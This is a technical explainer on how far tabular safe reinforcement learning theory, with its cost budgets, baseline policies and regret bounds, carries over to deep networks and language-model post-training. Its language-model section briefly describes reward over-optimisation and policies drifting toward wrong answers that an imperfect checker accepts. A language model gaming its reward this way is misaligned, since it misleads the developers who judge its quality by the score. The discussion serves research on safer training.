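# What transfers from tabular safe reinforcement learning theory to large neural network systems

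## What is safe reinforcement learning, and what would it mean for its theory to transfer?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Safe reinforcement learning also requires some measure of harm to stay within bounds. Stricter versions require this from the first action, before the agent has learned which actions cause harm. The field developed around robots, vehicles and industrial control, and since 2023 researchers have also applied it to language models.

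"Safe" has several meanings in this literature. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang et al., 2022) lists several, including never reaching a state that humans have labelled unsafe, being able to return from any state the agent visits, and acting in line with human desires. Most of the theory uses a narrower definition, a numerical limit on a predefined cost.

Strong theorems exist for that narrower problem. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent can approach the best permitted behaviour and, with high probability, never deploy a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit. The proof covers tabular problems, which have few enough states and actions to keep a separate estimate for each state-action pair. Other proofs cover problems that a linear model describes exactly. Deep networks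 and language models fit neither description, and it is unclear how much of the theory transfers to them.

### A robot with a collision budget

A robot carries parcels across a warehouse floor divided into 25 squares. Its state is the square it occupies and whether it holds a parcel, so there are 50 states. It has four actions, one for each direction. Each delivery run is an episode and ends after 20 steps, which is the horizon. The robot earns a reward of 1 for a delivery and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state at each step.

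A value function measures how good a policy is from a given point onwards. For a policy $\pi$, a state $s$ at step $h$ and a horizon $H$, it is the expected total of some quantity $g$ over the rest of the episode:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s; g) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=h}^{H} g(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_h = s\right]$$

Putting the reward $r$ in place of $g$ gives the expected deliveries, and putting the cost $c$ there gives the expected collisions. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of maximising the first while limiting the second:

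$$\max_{\pi} V_1^{\pi}(\mu; r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_1^{\pi}(\mu; c) \le \tau$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states and $\tau$ is the cost budget, the limit on expected total cost per episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the learning version of the problem, the agent knows the budget but has to estimate the rewards, costs and transitions between states from experience.

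Suppose the budget is an average of 0.5 collisions per run and the robot has two sensible routes. The short one, through a busy aisle, succeeds 95% of the time and averages 0.9 collisions. The long one averages 0.1 collisions but succeeds only 60% of the time, because the robot often runs out of steps. The best permitted policy chooses between them by a fair coin toss, which averages 0.775 deliveries and 0.5 collisions per run. Half of its runs therefore take the short route, even though that route's average is well over budget, and a CMDP allows this because it constrains the average over all runs.

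Some constraints are stricter than a limit on expected cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms, some of which require the limit to hold with probability one, over the whole episode or at every step. It notes that such constraints usually lower the reward. An expected-cost limit can also be demanding if the budget is small enough, because the probability of at least one collision cannot exceed the expected number of collisions. A budget of 0.5 expected collisions caps the chance of any collision at one half, and a budget of 0.001 caps it at one in a thousand.

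### Regret, constraint violation and the time at which safety matters

Theorists score a learning agent on two totals. Regret is the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ that keeps within the budget. Over $K$ episodes, with policy $\pi^k$ in episode $k$, it is

$$\text{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_1^{\pi^*}(\mu; r) - V_1^{\pi^k}(\mu; r)\right)$$

If the robot keeps to the long route for 100 runs, it loses 0.175 deliveries per run and its regret is 17.5. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of runs $K$, typically like $\sqrt{K}$, so its average loss per run shrinks towards zero.

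Constraint violation is the amount by which the expected cost of a deployed policy exceeds the budget. How one adds it up matters a great deal. A common total, which Liu and colleagues use for one of their two algorithms, sums the signed differences over all episodes and only then replaces a negative result with zero. Ten runs on the short route exceed the budget by 0.4 each, ten runs on the long route fall short of it by 0.4 each, and the total violation is zero. A reader who sees "zero cumulative violation" in an abstract should check whether cautious episodes have paid for reckless ones. The stronger requirement is

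$$\mathbb{P}\left(V_1^{\pi^k}(\mu; c) \le \tau \ \text{ for every } k \le K\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small failure probability that the user picks. No offsetting between episodes is possible here. An individual run can still go over 0.5 collisions, since the limit applies to each policy's expected cost.

Safety guarantees also differ in when the limit has to hold. Wachi and colleagues distinguish safety during training from safety after convergence, when the agent has finished learning. Their table of which algorithms have a proof of either lists neither for constrained policy optimisation and PPO-Lagrangian, two well-known methods for deep networks. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns that Lagrangian methods, which penalise cost with an adjustable weight, can break the limit while the weight is still adapting. Those violations are real collisions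 if a robot learns in a real warehouse, but if it learns in a simulator, only the final policy can hurt anybody, so the weaker guarantee of safety after convergence may be enough.

### What the proofs rely on

Nearly all the proofs start from a confidence set, which is built from data and contains the true model or value with a stated probability. In the tabular case, its width shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits to a state and action. Optimism means choosing actions by the best value consistent with the data, so the robot tries an aisle it has seldom used. Pessimism means using the worst such value, so the robot treats that aisle as dangerous until it has enough evidence that the aisle is safe. Safe exploration algorithms often apply optimism to the reward and pessimism to the cost.

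A baseline policy is one that people trust before learning starts, and the long route would qualify. The robot can fall back on it. The policy's slack, the gap between the budget and its expected cost (here 0.4), determines how much the robot can experiment.

### From tables to networks

The robot's table has 200 entries. If its state were instead a camera image of 84 by 84 grey pixels, there would be 256 to the power 7,056 possible states, and the robot would almost never see the same one twice, so visit counts would be useless. It would need function approximation, which uses a formula with adjustable parameters to apply what the robot learned in one state to similar states.

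Much of the theory still holds with a linear formula. A linear MDP is a problem whose rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features, and the number of features replaces the number of states in the theory. Liu and colleagues cite one such result in which both regret and violation grow in proportion to $dH^3\sqrt{K}$, where $d$ is the number of features and the number of states does not appear. However, this relies on the strong assumption that someone supplies the right features before learning begins.

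A neural network learns its own features and changes them as it trains. Updating it on one image also shifts its estimates for others in ways that can't be tracked with simple counts, and the formula that turned data into a confidence set no longer applies. Gu and colleagues describe a substantial body of work on tabular and linear CMDPs, but call work on deep CMDPs relatively new. Bista lists assuming that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks as a practical pitfall.

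Deep safe reinforcement learning addresses the same problem as the tabular theory, maximising expected reward under a cost budget. One network represents the policy, and two others, the critics, estimate future reward and future cost. However, there is no longer a justified bound on how wrong the critics might be.

### Language models in the same scheme

Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text, then train it further in a stage called post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning. The standard early method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an OpenAI team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that human labellers had written. The labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network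 that scores responses so that the difference between two scores predicts which response a person would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to generate responses with higher scores.

The pieces correspond to the robot's as follows.

| Element | Delivery robot | Language-model post-training |
|---|---|---|
| State | Square and load | Prompt |
| Action | One move | A whole response |
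| Horizon | 20 steps | 1 step |
| Reward | Delivery | Score from a reward model or an automatic check |
| Cost | Collision | Score from a cost model, if there is one |
| Baseline policy | Long route | Reference policy |

The reference policy is the language model from which reinforcement learning starts and to which the trained model stays close. The objective, with prompt $x$, response $y$ and reward $r$, is

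$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right)\right]$$

The second term is the KL penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence weighted by $\beta$. The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The OpenAI team added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, which is training so hard against a learned reward that true quality falls while the score rises.

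This objective has an exact solution, in which $\pi(y|x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training as tilting the reference policy toward high-reward responses. If the reference policy gives a poor answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1, the good answer's probability rises to about 45% at $\beta = 0.5$ and to more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

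The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, so it is not itself a safety constraint. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that, in training with an imperfect automatic checker, the penalty does not determine whether the policy moves towards correct answers or towards wrong answers that the checker accepts. We can infer a low rate of wrongly accepted answers only if the reference policy already had a low rate and the permitted movement is small. The theory also requires measuring a strictly safe baseline's expected cost against a budget, which researchers usually haven't done for the reference policy.

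The second mismatch is in the reward. Liu and colleagues assume that the noise in observed rewards and costs averages out to zero, so the true values can be estimated from repeated visits. But a reward model's errors are systematic. Scoring the same bad answer repeatedly gives the same wrong score, and more training against the reward model makes the problem worse.

Partly for this reason, many developers now replace the reward model with an automatic check wherever they can. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the KL-penalised objective but gives a reward of 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise, using roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and exact instruction following. Over-optimisation still occurred as the team lowered $\beta$. The model moved further from its starting point, and its average score across all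 evaluations usually dropped. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers chose verifiable rewards because noise from a learned reward model could dominate the training signal.

Developers have since loosened the tie to the reference policy. DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used a KL coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift from a recent model rather than from the original one. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the coefficient, $\beta$, to zero. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that other recent recipes also drop the penalty for rule-based rewards, since it slows training and may not improve results. They warn that dropping it is riskier when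 the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge.

None of these objectives contains a cost budget. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds one, using a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model that gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Ideally, no response would score above zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every possible response, the paper instead requires the average score plus an adjustable margin to be at most zero. This has the same problem as the robot's coin toss, and it is worse here because the negative scores of harmless responses can offset the positive scores of harmful ones. Nine bland responses at −1 and one dangerous response at +5 average −0.4, which satisfies the constraint at any margin up to 0.4.

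### Three grades of transfer

We can distinguish three grades of transfer from safe reinforcement learning theory to large neural network systems, because a simple yes or no would be too coarse.

At the highest grade, the guarantee transfers because the theorem's assumptions and conclusion both hold for the large system. The exponential formula for the KL-penalised optimum is an example, because its derivation doesn't depend on the size of the model. However, the formula describes the optimum, which actual training only approximates. Anyone who claims this grade for a safety theorem has to show that the costs are the true ones, that the confidence set contains the truth, and that the bound is tight enough to matter. For example, a guarantee that the robot will average fewer than 30 collisions in a 20-step run is true but useless.

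At the next weaker grade, the algorithm transfers and works with a neural network, but its proof no longer applies. An example would be an adjustable penalty on cost that keeps a deep agent near its cost budget on a set of benchmark tasks. The evidence at this grade is experimental, so it covers only the tested tasks, network sizes and random seeds.

Often only the design rule transfers. Advice such as "stay near the data when the reward is uncertain" still points in the right direction, but the procedure and its constants have to come from elsewhere. In the tabular proofs, a formula sets how cautious the agent should be, based on the number of visits and the chosen failure probability. The KL coefficient has no such formula. The *Tulu 3* team tried several values and settled on 0.05 for its smaller model, fifty times the value in *DeepSeek-R1*.

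## How do tabular algorithms stay safe in every episode, and what does that cost?

A robot that has never entered an aisle has no data on how often it would collide there. A tabular algorithm still has to enter an estimate for that aisle in its table, and whether the estimate is low or high determines whether the robot can exceed its cost budget while it learns.

### Optimism about reward and cost

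The simplest choice is to be optimistic about both rewards and costs. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses an algorithm of this kind called OptCMDP. Before each episode, OptCMDP picks the most favourable CMDP whose rewards, costs and transition probabilities are consistent with the data so far. It solves that CMDP as though it were the real problem and uses the resulting policy for the episode. It treats an aisle that the robot has never entered as nearly free of collisions, so the robot goes there, and the algorithm corrects its estimate after any collisions.

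OptCMDP does not need to be given a safe policy in advance. With high probability the real problem is among the candidates, so if any policy meets the budget, the optimistic problem has a solution from the first episode. The drawback is that the agent learns what is unsafe by doing it. Regret and total constraint violation both grow in proportion to $\sqrt{S\mathcal{N}H^4K}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the horizon, $K$ the number of episodes and $\mathcal{N}$ the number of non-zero transition probabilities. The violation total counts only the amounts over budget, so episodes under budget do not offset episodes over it.

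If the total violation grows like $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, the average per episode shrinks towards zero, but the total can grow without limit. A hundred times as many episodes allow ten times as much violation.

### OptPess-LP, step by step

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, still uses optimistic estimates of reward but switches to pessimistic estimates of cost. It requires a baseline policy $\pi^0$ whose expected cost $c^0$ is known and strictly below the budget $\tau$, which leaves a slack of $\Delta = \tau - c^0$. Each episode $k$ then goes as follows.

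The algorithm first computes $N_h^k(s,a)$, the number of earlier episodes in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. It keeps separate counts for each step because the transition probabilities may change during an episode, so the warehouse robot's 200 state-action pairs become 4,000 cells. From the visits to each cell, it computes an average reward $\hat r$, an average cost $\hat c$ and the observed frequency $\hat P$ of each next state.

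Next it computes a confidence radius for each cell:

$$\beta_h^k(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{Z}{\max(N_h^k(s,a),\,1)}}, \qquad Z = \ln\frac{16\,S^2 A H K}{\delta}$$

Here $A$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ the permitted failure probability. The radius comes mainly from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many noisy observations can be from its mean. The logarithm contains a large product because the limits have to hold for all cells and episodes at once.

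The algorithm then inflates both the reward and the cost:

$$\bar r = \hat r + \left(1 + SH + \frac{4H(1+SH)}{\Delta}\right)\beta, \qquad \bar c = \hat c + (1 + HS)\,\beta$$

The first addition is the optimism and the second the pessimism. Both shrink as the visits accumulate.

The inflated cost determines which policies the agent may use. Write $V^{\pi}(\bar c, \hat P)$ for the expected total of $\bar c$ over an episode when the transitions follow $\hat P$. The pessimistically safe policy set is

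$$\Pi^k = \begin{cases} \{\pi^0\} & \text{if } V^{\pi^0}(\bar c, \hat P) \ge (\tau + c^0)/2 \\ \{\pi : V^{\pi}(\bar c, \hat P) \le \tau\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Early on, the inflated costs are so large that even the baseline fails the test $V^{\pi}(\bar c, \hat P) \le \tau$, and possibly no policy passes it. The agent runs the baseline and collects data until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between $c^0$ and $\tau$. From then on, the baseline and policies close to it pass the test with a margin. The algorithm solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest inflated reward among those that pass. It runs that policy for one episode and updates the counts.

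### Why no episode goes over budget

The proof starts from a "good event", which has probability at least $1-\delta$ and in which every estimate in the table is within its radius of the true value. Even then, two errors could make a policy look safer than it is.

One is an error in the cost of an action, which is at most $\beta$. The other is an error in the transitions. Each of the $S$ next-state probabilities can be wrong by up to $\beta$, and the cost still to come after any next state is at most $H$, so this error is at most $HS\beta$ per step. The inflation of $(1+HS)\beta$ covers both. It follows that

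$$V^{\pi}(c, P) \le V^{\pi}(\bar c, \hat P) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

where $c$ and $P$ are the true costs and transitions. Any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget therefore has a true expected cost within the budget. The baseline is safe by assumption, so every policy that the agent ever deploys is safe.

The guarantee has to cover every policy because the linear program searches the whole policy space for high reward and would readily select a policy whose danger the estimates understate. Under the good event, no such policy exists. If the estimates were accurate only for most policies, the search could select one of the exceptions.

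### Why less slack means more regret

A small slack reduces reward in two ways. First, it lengthens the baseline phase, in which the agent earns only what the baseline earns. Liu and colleagues bound the length of this phase by order $H^4S^3A/\min(\Delta,\Delta^2)$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

The second cost comes later. The usual argument for optimism is that the chosen policy's inflated reward is at least as high as the best policy's true reward. Here the best policy $\pi^*$ may fail the pessimistic test, so the agent cannot choose it. What passes is a mixture that plays $\pi^*$ with probability $\gamma$ and the baseline otherwise. If the inflated estimate overstates the cost of $\pi^*$ by $e$, the proof guarantees

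$$\gamma \ge \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + 2e}$$

With a slack of 1 and an overstatement of 1, the agent can play the best policy at least a third of the time. With a slack of 0.1, the guarantee falls to one time in 21. To make up for the lost reward, Liu and colleagues enlarge the exploration bonus by the term with $\Delta$ in its denominator. A larger bonus keeps the agent returning to unfamiliar cells for longer, including those that turn out to pay nothing. The resulting regret is

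$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^3}{\Delta}\sqrt{S^3AK} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min(\Delta,\Delta^2)}\right)$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. For large $K$ the first term dominates, so halving the slack doubles the bound.

### A worked example

Take a small problem with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode. The slack is 1, the failure probability is 0.05 and the agent will run for a billion episodes. Then

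$$Z = \ln\frac{16 \times 20^2 \times 4 \times 10 \times 10^9}{0.05} \approx 36.2$$

Suppose that the baseline follows one fixed path, so that every baseline episode adds one visit to the same ten cells. This is the best case, because a baseline that wanders spreads its visits more thinly. After $N$ baseline episodes with accurate cost averages, the baseline's pessimistic cost is $c^0 + H(1+HS)\sqrt{Z/N}$. The agent may leave the baseline once the added part falls below half the slack:

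$$10 \times 201 \times \sqrt{\frac{36.2}{N}} < \frac{1}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N > 36.2 \times 4020^2 \approx 5.8 \times 10^8$$

At one episode per second, the agent would spend more than 18 years repeating what it could already do. In a run of 100 million episodes, it would never try anything else. Its constraint violation would be zero, as the theorem guarantees, and its regret would grow linearly.

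Most of this delay comes from the allowance for transition errors, which accounts for 200 of the 201 in the formula. The proof allows for all 20 next-state probabilities being wrong by the full radius in the harmful direction, followed by the maximum possible cost. Transitions on a fixed path have no randomness, but the formula doesn't take this into account. Until the agent has visited a cell about 1.5 million times, the cell's inflation stays above 1, the largest expected cost any action can have, so the pessimistic estimate is less informative than assuming that maximum.

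The length of the baseline phase depends much more on the number of states, the horizon and the slack than on the failure probability $\delta$. Cutting $\delta$ from 5% to 0.05% lengthens the phase by only 13%, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. Doubling the number of states makes the phase about four times as long, and doubling the horizon makes it about sixteen times as long. Reducing the slack from 1 to 0.1 makes it a hundred times as long. The warehouse robot, with 50 states, 20 steps and a slack of 0.4, would need at least 460 billion baseline runs out of a planned trillion.

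The regret bound is no more useful at this scale. Even with all hidden constants and logarithms set to one, its leading term exceeds 10 per episode, the most an agent could lose, until $K$ passes about 320 million. Theorists routinely drop constants when they compare algorithms, but in this example the constants determine whether the agent explores at all.

### What DOPE improves

Liu and colleagues reported no experiments with OptPess-LP. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented it in *DOPE* and called its performance "singularly bad", because it chose the baseline for long stretches. One of their test problems had three states in a circle, two actions and six steps. Another modelled video streaming over a wireless link. The agent had to keep a 20-packet buffer from running empty while using the fast, expensive service in at most five of its ten steps on average. In both problems,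 the baseline used a fifth of the cost budget.

The formulas explain the result, because they require many episodes of baseline play even for toy problems with generous slack. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a million episodes planned, the three-state problem requires at least 220,000 episodes of baseline play. The streaming problem requires at least 37 million out of a planned 100 million.

DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration) keeps the inflated reward and inflated cost, and adds optimism about the transitions. In each episode it chooses a policy together with a transition model from the confidence set, maximizing the inflated reward while keeping the inflated cost within the budget. The chosen model may understate the policy's cost, but Bura and colleagues show that moving to the true model raises the expected cost by no more than the part of the inflation set aside for transition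 errors. The inflated cost is therefore still at least as high as the true cost.

DOPE also uses a tighter confidence radius, which depends on the estimated variance of each transition and shrinks much faster where the next state is almost certain. The leading term of the regret falls by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, to $SH^3\sqrt{AK}/\Delta$, and the bound on the baseline phase falls by a factor of $S$, to order $S^2AH^4/\Delta^2$. Yu and colleagues later removed another factor of $\sqrt{H}$ from the regret.

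Bura and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the baseline to pass DOPE's pessimistic test. On the fixed path in the worked example, that condition holds after about 390,000 episodes, roughly 1,500 times sooner than for OptPess-LP. The advantage is smaller if each next state is equally likely to be any of the 20, with about 440 million episodes for DOPE and 10 billion for OptPess-LP. DOPE as published fixes the length of its baseline phase in advance from a worst-case formula, so an implementer would have to check the condition during the run to get the full reduction in episodes.

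In experiments averaged over 20 random runs, both DOPE and OptPess-LP had zero constraint violation, and DOPE's regret moved from linear to $\sqrt{K}$ growth much earlier than OptPess-LP's. On the streaming problem, OptCMDP reached $\sqrt{K}$ growth even earlier than DOPE, but it violated the constraint heavily along the way.

When Bura and colleagues also varied the baseline policy, baselines that used more of the budget led to somewhat lower regret. From the theorem, one would expect higher regret, because these baselines leave less slack. The likely reason for the difference is that they also earn more reward, so the agent loses less while playing them. The bound doesn't reflect this because it assumes the maximum possible loss in every baseline episode.

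The guarantee covers only expected cost, so Bura and colleagues warn that a system could still spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states. This may be unacceptable where a single visit to such a state triggers an emergency shutdown, as when breakers trip in a power grid.

### When nobody knows a safe policy

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for cases where people know that a safe policy exists but don't have one. It needs only the number $c^0$, an expected cost that some policy achieves. Like OptCMDP, it estimates costs optimistically, but it also lowers the budget by a margin that shrinks over time. A Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on cost, pushes the agent towards meeting the lowered budget.

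The early episodes can exceed the real budget. Later episodes stay far enough below it to offset the excess, so the signed total of violations stays under a constant however long the agent runs. That constant can be enormous, because it is at least proportional to the number of episodes before the margin falls to half the slack, about $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ in the worked example. A "bounded violation" guarantee in an abstract can therefore allow more violations than any real system would have time to commit.

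### From states to features

All these algorithms store a separate table entry for every state. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the first comparable result for linear MDPs, with zero violation in every episode, regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ and a practical amount of computation. Earlier linear algorithms either allowed violations or imposed the limit at every step, which can be far too strict. For example, a drone can safely use a lot of power for a moment as long as it doesn't drain its battery.

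Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the $d$ known features of a state-action pair, and $\phi_i$ for the features of the pair that the agent met at step $h$ of episode $i$. A matrix takes the place of the visit counts:

$$\Lambda_h = I + \sum_{i<k} \phi_i \phi_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$$

This quantity, called an elliptical bonus, is small when the agent has seen many pairs with similar features, even if it has never seen this exact pair. If each pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, the bonus is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, almost the same as in the tabular case.

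The linear program must be replaced because its size grows with the number of states. Kitamura and colleagues instead use a policy that favours actions with a high sum of optimistic reward and $\lambda$ times a pessimistic safety value. A larger $\lambda$ makes the policy more cautious. The algorithm searches for the smallest $\lambda$ that passes the pessimistic test by repeatedly halving an interval. If even the largest permitted $\lambda$ fails, the agent plays the baseline for that episode. The best previous algorithm for this setting needed on the order of $K^H$ operations, or about $10^{30}$ for a thousand episodes of ten steps.

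The regret is

$$\tilde{O}\left(H^2\sqrt{d^3K} + \frac{d^3H^4}{\Delta^2} + \frac{H^4\sqrt{d^5K}}{\Delta}\right)$$

The regret bound does not depend on the number of states. Its first term matches the regret of LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear MDPs without constraints, so the other two terms are the extra regret from staying safe. The middle term covers the episodes spent on the baseline, and the number of these episodes grows only logarithmically with $K$. The $1/\Delta^2$ in this term is unavoidable, since a lower bound of that form already holds for constrained bandits, which are single-step problems. It is not yet known whether the last term needs its $1/\Delta$. The same factor appears in the regret of all the earlier safe algorithms that Kitamura and colleagues cite.

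The result is useful only when $d$ is small. With one feature per state-action pair, the worked example has $d = 80$, and the last term is about 45,000 times the leading term of Yu and colleagues' tabular bound.

The feature map has to be known because the confidence set accounts only for error from having too little data. If the true transitions are not linear in the chosen features, some error remains however much data the agent collects, but the elliptical bonus still shrinks. The agent would become less cautious about an estimate that was still wrong, and could deploy an unsafe policy with high stated confidence.

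Features also don't remove the need for a safe policy. Before the first episode there are no data from any pair, so the pessimistic test may reject everything. Someone has to supply a policy that can collect the first data without exceeding the budget.

Kitamura and colleagues tested the algorithm on several linear CMDPs. It never exceeded the limit, while the best previous linear algorithm did. Their proof covers one constraint and a fixed starting state. Several constraints would need several values of $\lambda$, but the search relies on the fact that, with exact values, raising a single $\lambda$ always makes the policy safer.

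### The assumptions in one place

These algorithms also assume that the agent knows its budget, or safety threshold. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, consider an agent that has to estimate the threshold from noisy observations, as a vehicle might on unfamiliar roads. Their algorithm, SPOT, averages the thresholds it has observed over a growing window of recent episodes. It can add a margin for caution or subtract one to encourage exploration. Regret and violation both grow like the square root of the number of episodes, so violation returns to OptCMDP's rate when the threshold is unknown.

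| Assumption | Its role in the proofs | What is known without it |
|---|---|---|
| A known, strictly safe baseline policy | Provides safe data until other policies pass the pessimistic test | Violation of order $\sqrt{K}$ (OptCMDP), or below a large constant if $c^0$ is known (OptPess-PrimalDual) |
| A known baseline cost, or an upper limit on it below the budget | Sets the exploration bonus and the end of the baseline phase | The agent can estimate it with extra baseline episodes |
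| A known cost budget | Defines the pessimistic test | Violation of order $\sqrt{K}$ (SPOT) |
| Few states and actions, or a known and exact feature map | Makes the confidence radius shrink at the same rate as the real error | These proofs give no valid confidence set |
| Noise in observed costs that averages out to zero | Makes average costs approach true costs | A systematic error stays however many visits there are |
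| Transitions and expected costs that stay the same between episodes | Keeps old data valid | The confidence set can exclude the current truth |
| A fixed starting state or starting distribution | Lets one test cover the whole episode | Open for the linear algorithm if an adversary picks the start |
| A single constraint | Reduces the linear algorithm's search to one number | Open for efficient linear algorithms with zero violation |

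## Do the theory's bounds predict when deep reinforcement learning succeeds?

According to its own formula, OptPess-LP needs more than half a billion baseline episodes on the worked example's 20 states. Deep agents learn the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway from scratch in under 1.5 million steps. The comparison is unfair because those agents have no cost budget to keep. But critics argue that the bounds for ordinary reinforcement learning, which only maximises reward, also miss real learning times by many orders of magnitude, can't even rank problems by difficulty, and depend on assumptions that neural networks break. If they are right, the bounds don't help practitioners predict whether training will work.

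### Checking the bounds against 155 benchmark problems

Most bounds contain quantities such as the number of states, which nobody knew for many video games. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) solved this by building exact tables for 155 benchmark problems, a dataset they call BRIDGE. It has 67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 small gridworlds. A program visited every reachable state and recorded every reward and transition. The tables for the largest problems have tens of millions of entries. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps, and every problem is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.

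The team then trained two standard deep algorithms on each problem for 5 million steps. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes small updates to a policy network to favour actions that did better than expected. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate each action's Q-value, the expected total reward after taking that action. Both explore by acting partly at random. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 problems and DQN in 117.

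For each problem, the team compared each bound with the number of steps the algorithm needed. In the formulas below, $S$, $A$ and $H$ are again the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. $L$ is the number of random episodes that gives an even chance of trying every action in every state, and $W$ is how many steps ahead a planner must look if it ignores all later rewards. The next subsection defines $H_{\text{eff}}$.

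| Bound | Formula | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Median error factor, PPO | Accuracy on whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | $H\lceil A^H/2\rceil$ | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Covering length | $HL$ | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning window | $H^2A^W$ | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Optimistic exploration | $SAH$ | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 67% |
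| Effective horizon | $H^2A^{H_{\text{eff}}}$ | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 86% |

These results support the critics for most of the older bounds. PPO succeeded on 61% of the problems, so always predicting success would have been nearly as accurate as the worst-case bound. The bound for optimistic exploration, the principle behind most of the tabular theory, is the closest in size but ranks the problems poorly. It describes an agent that seeks out unfamiliar states, which PPO and DQN don't do.

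### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues found that in 104 of the 155 problems, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would turn out best if all its later actions were random. PPO solved 77% of the problems with this property and 29% of the others.

They built a simple algorithm around this, called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). To choose its first action, GORP tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with random actions until the episode ends, and repeats this $m$ times. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward, then chooses the second action in the same way, and so on. This takes $H^2A^km$ steps in total, which equals $H^2A^{k+\log_A m}$. The effective horizon is the smallest exponent that works:

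$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

Here $m_k$ is the smallest number of repeats that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

For example, an agent might pass ten junctions, turning left or right at each, with only one correct sequence of turns. In one version, each correct turn gives a reward of 1 until the first mistake, and no turn gives a reward after that. Trying each turn once is then enough, because the correct turn yields a total reward of at least 1 and the wrong one yields 0. So $k = 1$, $m = 1$, the effective horizon is 1, and GORP needs $10^2 \times 2 = 200$ steps. If the agent receives the same total reward only at the end of the route, the effective horizon is still 1, although the planning window grows from 1 to 10.

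Now suppose that only the complete route earns a reward. After a correct first turn, random turns finish the route once in 512 attempts. GORP can get an even chance of success by trying every sequence of nine turns once and choosing the tenth at random. The effective horizon is then about 9, and GORP needs about 51,200 steps. Other values of $k$ give similar step counts.

Choosing actions by their value under random play can also lead to mistakes. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, describe a mountain race in which a runner chooses between a ridge and a forest and then makes one more choice. On the ridge, one option reaches the finish quickly, for a reward of 1, and the other ends in a chasm, for a reward of 0. Both forest options are worth ¾. If the second choice is random, the ridge is worth only ½ on average, so a runner who compares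 the routes this way takes the forest. A runner who looks two moves ahead takes the ridge and gets the reward of 1.

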